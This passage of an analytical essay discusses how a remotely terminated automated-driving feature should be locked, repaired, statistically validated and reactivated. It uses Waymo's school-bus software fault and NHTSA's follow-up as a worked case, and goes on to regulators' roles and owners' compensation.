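Storing a second copy of the lock in another of the car's computers helps keep the feature off, provided that the feature stays locked when the two copies disagree. However, a used computer from a scrapped car could then lock the feature in a car where it should be available. The server's record of the vehicle should determine which copy is correct.

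No user may override the lock, and "user" has to cover remote assistants, depot workers and mechanics with diagnostic tools as well as the driver, because they all have access that the driver lacks. Mechanics are the most likely to release the lock by accident, for example by resetting every stored fault after a repair. Engineers who need to override the lock to test a fix should get a signed permission with an expiry date, because a general override code will eventually leak online.

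### A restart after a safe stop

China's standard GB 44721:2026 has a weaker rule for a different situation, in which a Level 3 car has stopped by itself because the fallback user failed to take over. The system may then reactivate only after someone restarts the powertrain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN texts do not include this rule.

A restart is a sensible condition there. The car stopped because nobody responded, and switching it off and on again at least shows that someone is awake. But a restart is no evidence about how the software judges merging lorries. If the carmaker applied the same condition to a termination, a driver could stop in a lay-by, restart the car and have the motorway feature back within a minute. Most of the 5,000 cars would have it back by the next morning, because their owners would restart them to drive to work.

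A termination on the road also ends in a safe stop, so the same software could easily handle both conditions. The car should store two records, one that a restart clears and one that only a rescission clears. For an empty taxi, a restart proves even less, since the company may be able to restart it remotely with nobody nearby.

### From the fault to the return

Engineers first have to find the cause. They can replay the recordings on the saved copy of the faulty software until it misjudges the same lorries again. If one change makes the mistake disappear, and undoing the change brings it back, they can be fairly confident they have found the cause. This may be impossible with end-to-end systems. Even so, GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN experts' common view is that root-cause analysis is important for these systems too, and that they should not be a special case. Japan has proposed exploring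 explainability as a basis for finding and correcting causes. Until that work produces something usable, a company that can't find a cause will need much more test evidence to justify reactivating the feature.

The fix may be a few lines of code or a retrained model. According to a paper on AI in vehicle safety that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update. This is reasonable because retraining a model on thousands of merging lorries may also change how it responds to motorcycles.

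Testing starts with the original events. The old software has to fail the test before the new software passes it, since a test that both versions pass doesn't show whether the repair works. Engineers then vary the lorry's length, speed and angle, the light and the weather. They should keep some of these variations from the people who write the fix, who could otherwise unintentionally tune it to the test. They also need to check for overcorrection, such as a car that now brakes for lorries on a parallel road.

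The manufacturer next revises the safety case. The old version presumably included a claim that the feature handles merging traffic, supported by evidence that turned out to be inadequate. As well as describing the fix, the manufacturer has to explain why its earlier tests missed the fault and check which other claims depend on the same tests. For example, if the simulator never produced lorries longer than 16 metres, the claim about overtaking coaches may be just as weak.

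Someone outside the team that wrote the fix should decide whether to release it. One person on shift may terminate the feature within minutes, but reactivating it is seldom as urgent, so the company can require approval from several people and a written record.

The release is a signed command with a higher serial number than the termination command. It should name the repaired software version, so that vehicles still running the old one stay locked. After unlocking, the feature should stay off until someone requests it, because a car that started driving itself when it received a message would surprise its occupants.

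The feature returns in a few vehicles first, perhaps 50 taxis in daylight with trained drivers on board, and then without the drivers. The company should write down beforehand what would stop the return, because if it sets the limits afterwards, it will be tempted to explain away the first bad result. It might decide to disable the feature again after a single near miss of the kind that led to the shutdown, and to expand to 200 taxis after 40 days without one.

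### Who may withdraw the termination

A company that voluntarily terminated a feature may usually reactivate it on its own authority, but it may still have to explain the repair to the regulator. In its letter on the flooded-road recall, NHTSA (2026) accepted Waymo's restriction as an interim remedy and required the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

If an authority ordered the termination, reactivation takes two steps. The authority lifts its order, and the company then sends the signed release, because the authority normally has no signing key. Lifting the order permits reactivation but does not require it, so a company that has found another fault in the meantime should keep the feature off.

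Sometimes the regulator and the company both act. In *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, Dnistran reported both the Californian ban and Waymo's own nationwide pause. Waymo can end its pause itself, but it also needs the department's consent to resume in California.

The vehicle's software should be able to record several terminations at once. If it uses a single switch, the first release to arrive unlocks the feature, regardless of who sent it or why. A better design keeps a list of terminations, each with its own serial number, and a release removes only the one it names. The feature becomes available when the list is empty. If each entry also states where it applies, the same design works for a private car that crosses a border.

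A company may also hold back a release for a commercial reason, such as selling owners a newer version. The list can't prevent that, so an authority that lifts an order may want to ask the company when it plans to act on that decision.

### How much driving proves a repair

Suppose failures happen independently at a rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

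e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

To show that a fault now injures someone less often than once per 2 million km, the company must drive 6 million km without such an injury. A trial group of 50 taxis, each driving 300 km a day, would cover 15,000 km a day and take 400 days. If the fault injures one person during the trial, the upper bound on the injury rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the distance driven, and the company needs 9.5 million km, or 632 days.

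Even 400 days without an injury would show only that the repair had reduced the injury rate from the suspected one per 2 million km. To show that the remaining rate is below one per 10 million km, the rate at which a properly working taxi in the example has injury crashes of any kind, the trial group would need 2,000 days without an injury.

The whole fleet could drive the 6 million km in ten days. If the repair had done nothing, both trials would cause three expected injuries if they ran to the end. The small trial is safer mainly because it gives engineers more time to react before injuries occur. If they take a day to recognise a failed repair and lock the feature again, the full fleet causes 0.3 expected injuries during that day and the 50 taxis cause 0.0075.

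Counting near misses shortens the trial. If the fault causes ten near misses for every injury, it causes one near miss per 200,000 km. An improvement can then be measured after the 50 taxis have driven 600,000 km, which takes 40 days. This works only if the repair reduces injuries along with near misses. If the repaired taxi brakes earlier but still fails to detect some pedestrians, near misses could fall a lot and injuries hardly at all.

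Most of the proof therefore has to come from staged scenarios and simulation. Suppose the old software failed in 20% of simulated merges of the dangerous kind, and the new software passes 300 different ones without a failure. By the same formula, its failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%, a twentyfold improvement. If the scenarios represent real traffic, the fault should now injure someone less than once per 40 million km. The trial group would have to drive 120 million km to prove that on the road, which would take about 22 years.

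This argument can fail because its condition about real traffic may not hold. Three hundred small variations on one recording provide little more evidence than one test. The simulator and the driving software may also share a mistaken assumption. If both use the same wrong model of how lorries merge, the software will predict the simulated lorries perfectly and still misjudge real ones. Simulated cameras rarely get as dirty as real ones. A simulation of the driving software alone also leaves out the people who advise it, whose role turned out to matter in Austin.

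The UN rules, as UNECE describes them, combine virtual, track and real-world tests so that each can expose errors in the others. But according to Sidley, the draft Global Technical Regulation set no objective, quantitative performance requirements, so the company has to propose how much evidence is enough.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's experience with school buses is the best public example of how hard it is to confirm that a fix has worked. The taxis kept operating throughout, so it did not involve a remote termination.

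The fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had functions that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on, according to NHTSA's recall report. Neither the existing functions nor the new predictions were obviously dangerous alone, and each could easily have passed a separate test.

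Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and its Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The first vehicles received it six days later, after validation reported as successful, and the last received it on 17 November. Waymo linked no collisions to the fault but did link 12 citations, the latest from 14 November.

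NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo taxi in Atlanta that had stopped for a bus, then driven around it and passed close to children getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses, until the company had finished its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it had made a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, and by 1 December it had received its 20th citation of the school year there, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

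When asked about the investigation, Waymo cited its overall safety record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That record is a good reason not to stop the whole fleet, but the district had asked for much less. School buses run at known hours, so Waymo could have paused service in one city for a few hours a day while it checked the fix. Some passengers would have ridden with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses, and Waymo would have lost some trips.

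In the two weeks after the update, the fleet would have driven about 6.4 million km at the rate NHTSA had recorded. If no failures occurred, that distance would be enough to exclude a rate of one failure per 2 million km by the 3/n rule. But most of those kilometres did not involve school buses. To show that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in a violation, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation. A group of 50 taxis that each met one stopped bus per school day would take 600 school days to reach that number, or more than three school years.

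An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the independent US accident investigator, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

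The software repair could not have prevented this, because the taxi had stopped correctly and then acted on an agent's wrong answer. A test against "similar events" has to cover everything that can lead to the same outcome, including the agent's screen, training and time pressure. Waymo could also program its cars not to pass a bus when they detect an extended stop arm, even if an agent says to proceed. A car that detected an extended arm by mistake would then need another way to get moving.

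On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to replace its first investigation. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents after 17 November 2025, which make up most of those it has identified, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

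"Most" is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents until November 2026, the count covers roughly 36 school weeks after the fix, and a fleet of constant size with an unchanged incident rate would have had 80% of its incidents in those weeks. A share of 60% would then mean that the rate had fallen by more than half. If NHTSA stopped counting at the end of January, only about eight school weeks after the fix, any majority would mean that the rate had risen.

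Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. This suggests something improved after the original fix, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it. The query opened almost a year after the update was complete. A regulator that had to approve reactivating a terminated feature would have asked for the encounter counts at the start.

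### The cost of a strict lock

Critics of a strict lock can point out that it keeps a useful feature off long after the danger has gone, and the example supports them. If human drivers cover the whole distance the healthy taxis would have driven, each day of termination causes 0.09 extra injuries at the rates assumed earlier. Keeping the rest of the fleet locked for the full 400 days of the trial would cause about 35 extra injuries.

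If only expected injuries count, the feature should return once the chance that the repair has failed drops below 30%. The threshold for terminating it is the same, because both decisions rest on the same comparison. Requiring 95% confidence, based on road driving, that the repair worked would therefore do more harm than good, at least with these invented rates and if the taxis are safer than the drivers who replace them.

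But a company that wants its service back is a poor judge of that chance, and the school-bus case shows that incidents can continue after a fix that looked complete. The calculation is also a reason to decide quickly. A strict lock allows this, because it only prevents the feature from returning without a decision. How long the decision takes depends on the evidence required and on who has to agree.

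Partial reactivation is the most useful way to shorten the wait. The carmaker might reactivate the motorway feature only in traffic jams below 40 km/h, where traffic is slow enough for the car to stop even if it misjudges a lorry. A taxi company might reactivate automated driving on quiet streets before busy ones. But the limit must not depend on the faulty component. If the software can't reliably recognise heavy rain, allowing the feature only in dry weather is no safer than reactivating it fully.

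An authority should also have a deadline, such as 30 days from receiving complete evidence, to lift its order, narrow it or explain in writing what is missing. If it misses the deadline, the feature should stay locked, because the delay doesn't show that the lorries are safe, but the case should automatically go to someone more senior. Companies will complain, with some justification, that an authority can restart the 30 days by calling the evidence incomplete. Allowing it to ask for more evidence only once would limit this.

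An appeal protects a company from a mistaken or overcautious authority. The feature should normally stay off during the appeal, because reactivating an unsafe feature can injure someone, whereas an unnecessary delay mostly causes expense and inconvenience. That argument weakens as the months pass and more people travel with drivers who are less safe than the feature. The appeal body should therefore be able to order the feature reactivated in a small number of vehicles, which would also produce evidence for its decision.

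### Owners while the feature is off

Unlike a taxi company that disables its own fleet, a private owner bears the cost of a termination that someone else ordered. American manufacturers must repair safety defects free of charge, as the tracking site Vehicle Safety Recalls notes, but a free repair does not compensate owners for months without a feature that may have cost several thousand dollars. Subscriptions are simpler because the carmaker can stop charging on the day it sends the command, and the contract should require it to.

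For a feature bought outright, the contract could provide a partial refund that grows the longer the feature stays off. If the feature cost €4,000 and is expected to last ten years, each month without it is worth about €33. The refund would give the carmaker a reason to finish the repair, but also a reason to avoid disabling the feature in the first place or to reactivate it too early. The amount should therefore be modest, and the person who makes those decisions should not be responsible for paying it.

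Some owners lose mobility as well as money while the feature is off. Someone who bought a car with an ADSF-2 feature because of failing eyesight can't simply switch to driving it manually. The carmaker should keep a record of customers who have told it they are in this position and offer them transport, which is affordable if there are few of them.

Owners also need to know why the feature is off, what has to happen before it returns, and when they will next get an update. Used-car buyers need the same information before they pay, but a factory reset will have removed the messages sent to the seller. A public register that shows a feature's status by vehicle identification number would solve this, as recall registers already do for recalls.

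The hardest case is a carmaker that goes out of business while the feature is locked. If nobody holds the signing key, nobody can unlock the feature, even if the fault was minor and another company could repair it. Removing the lock automatically would be wrong, because nobody would be monitoring the cars. An authority could require the carmaker to deposit the key with a trustee, who would give it only to a successor that takes over the safety case and the monitoring. If no company wants those duties, the feature stays off for the rest of the car's life and the owner becomes one of the carmaker's creditors.
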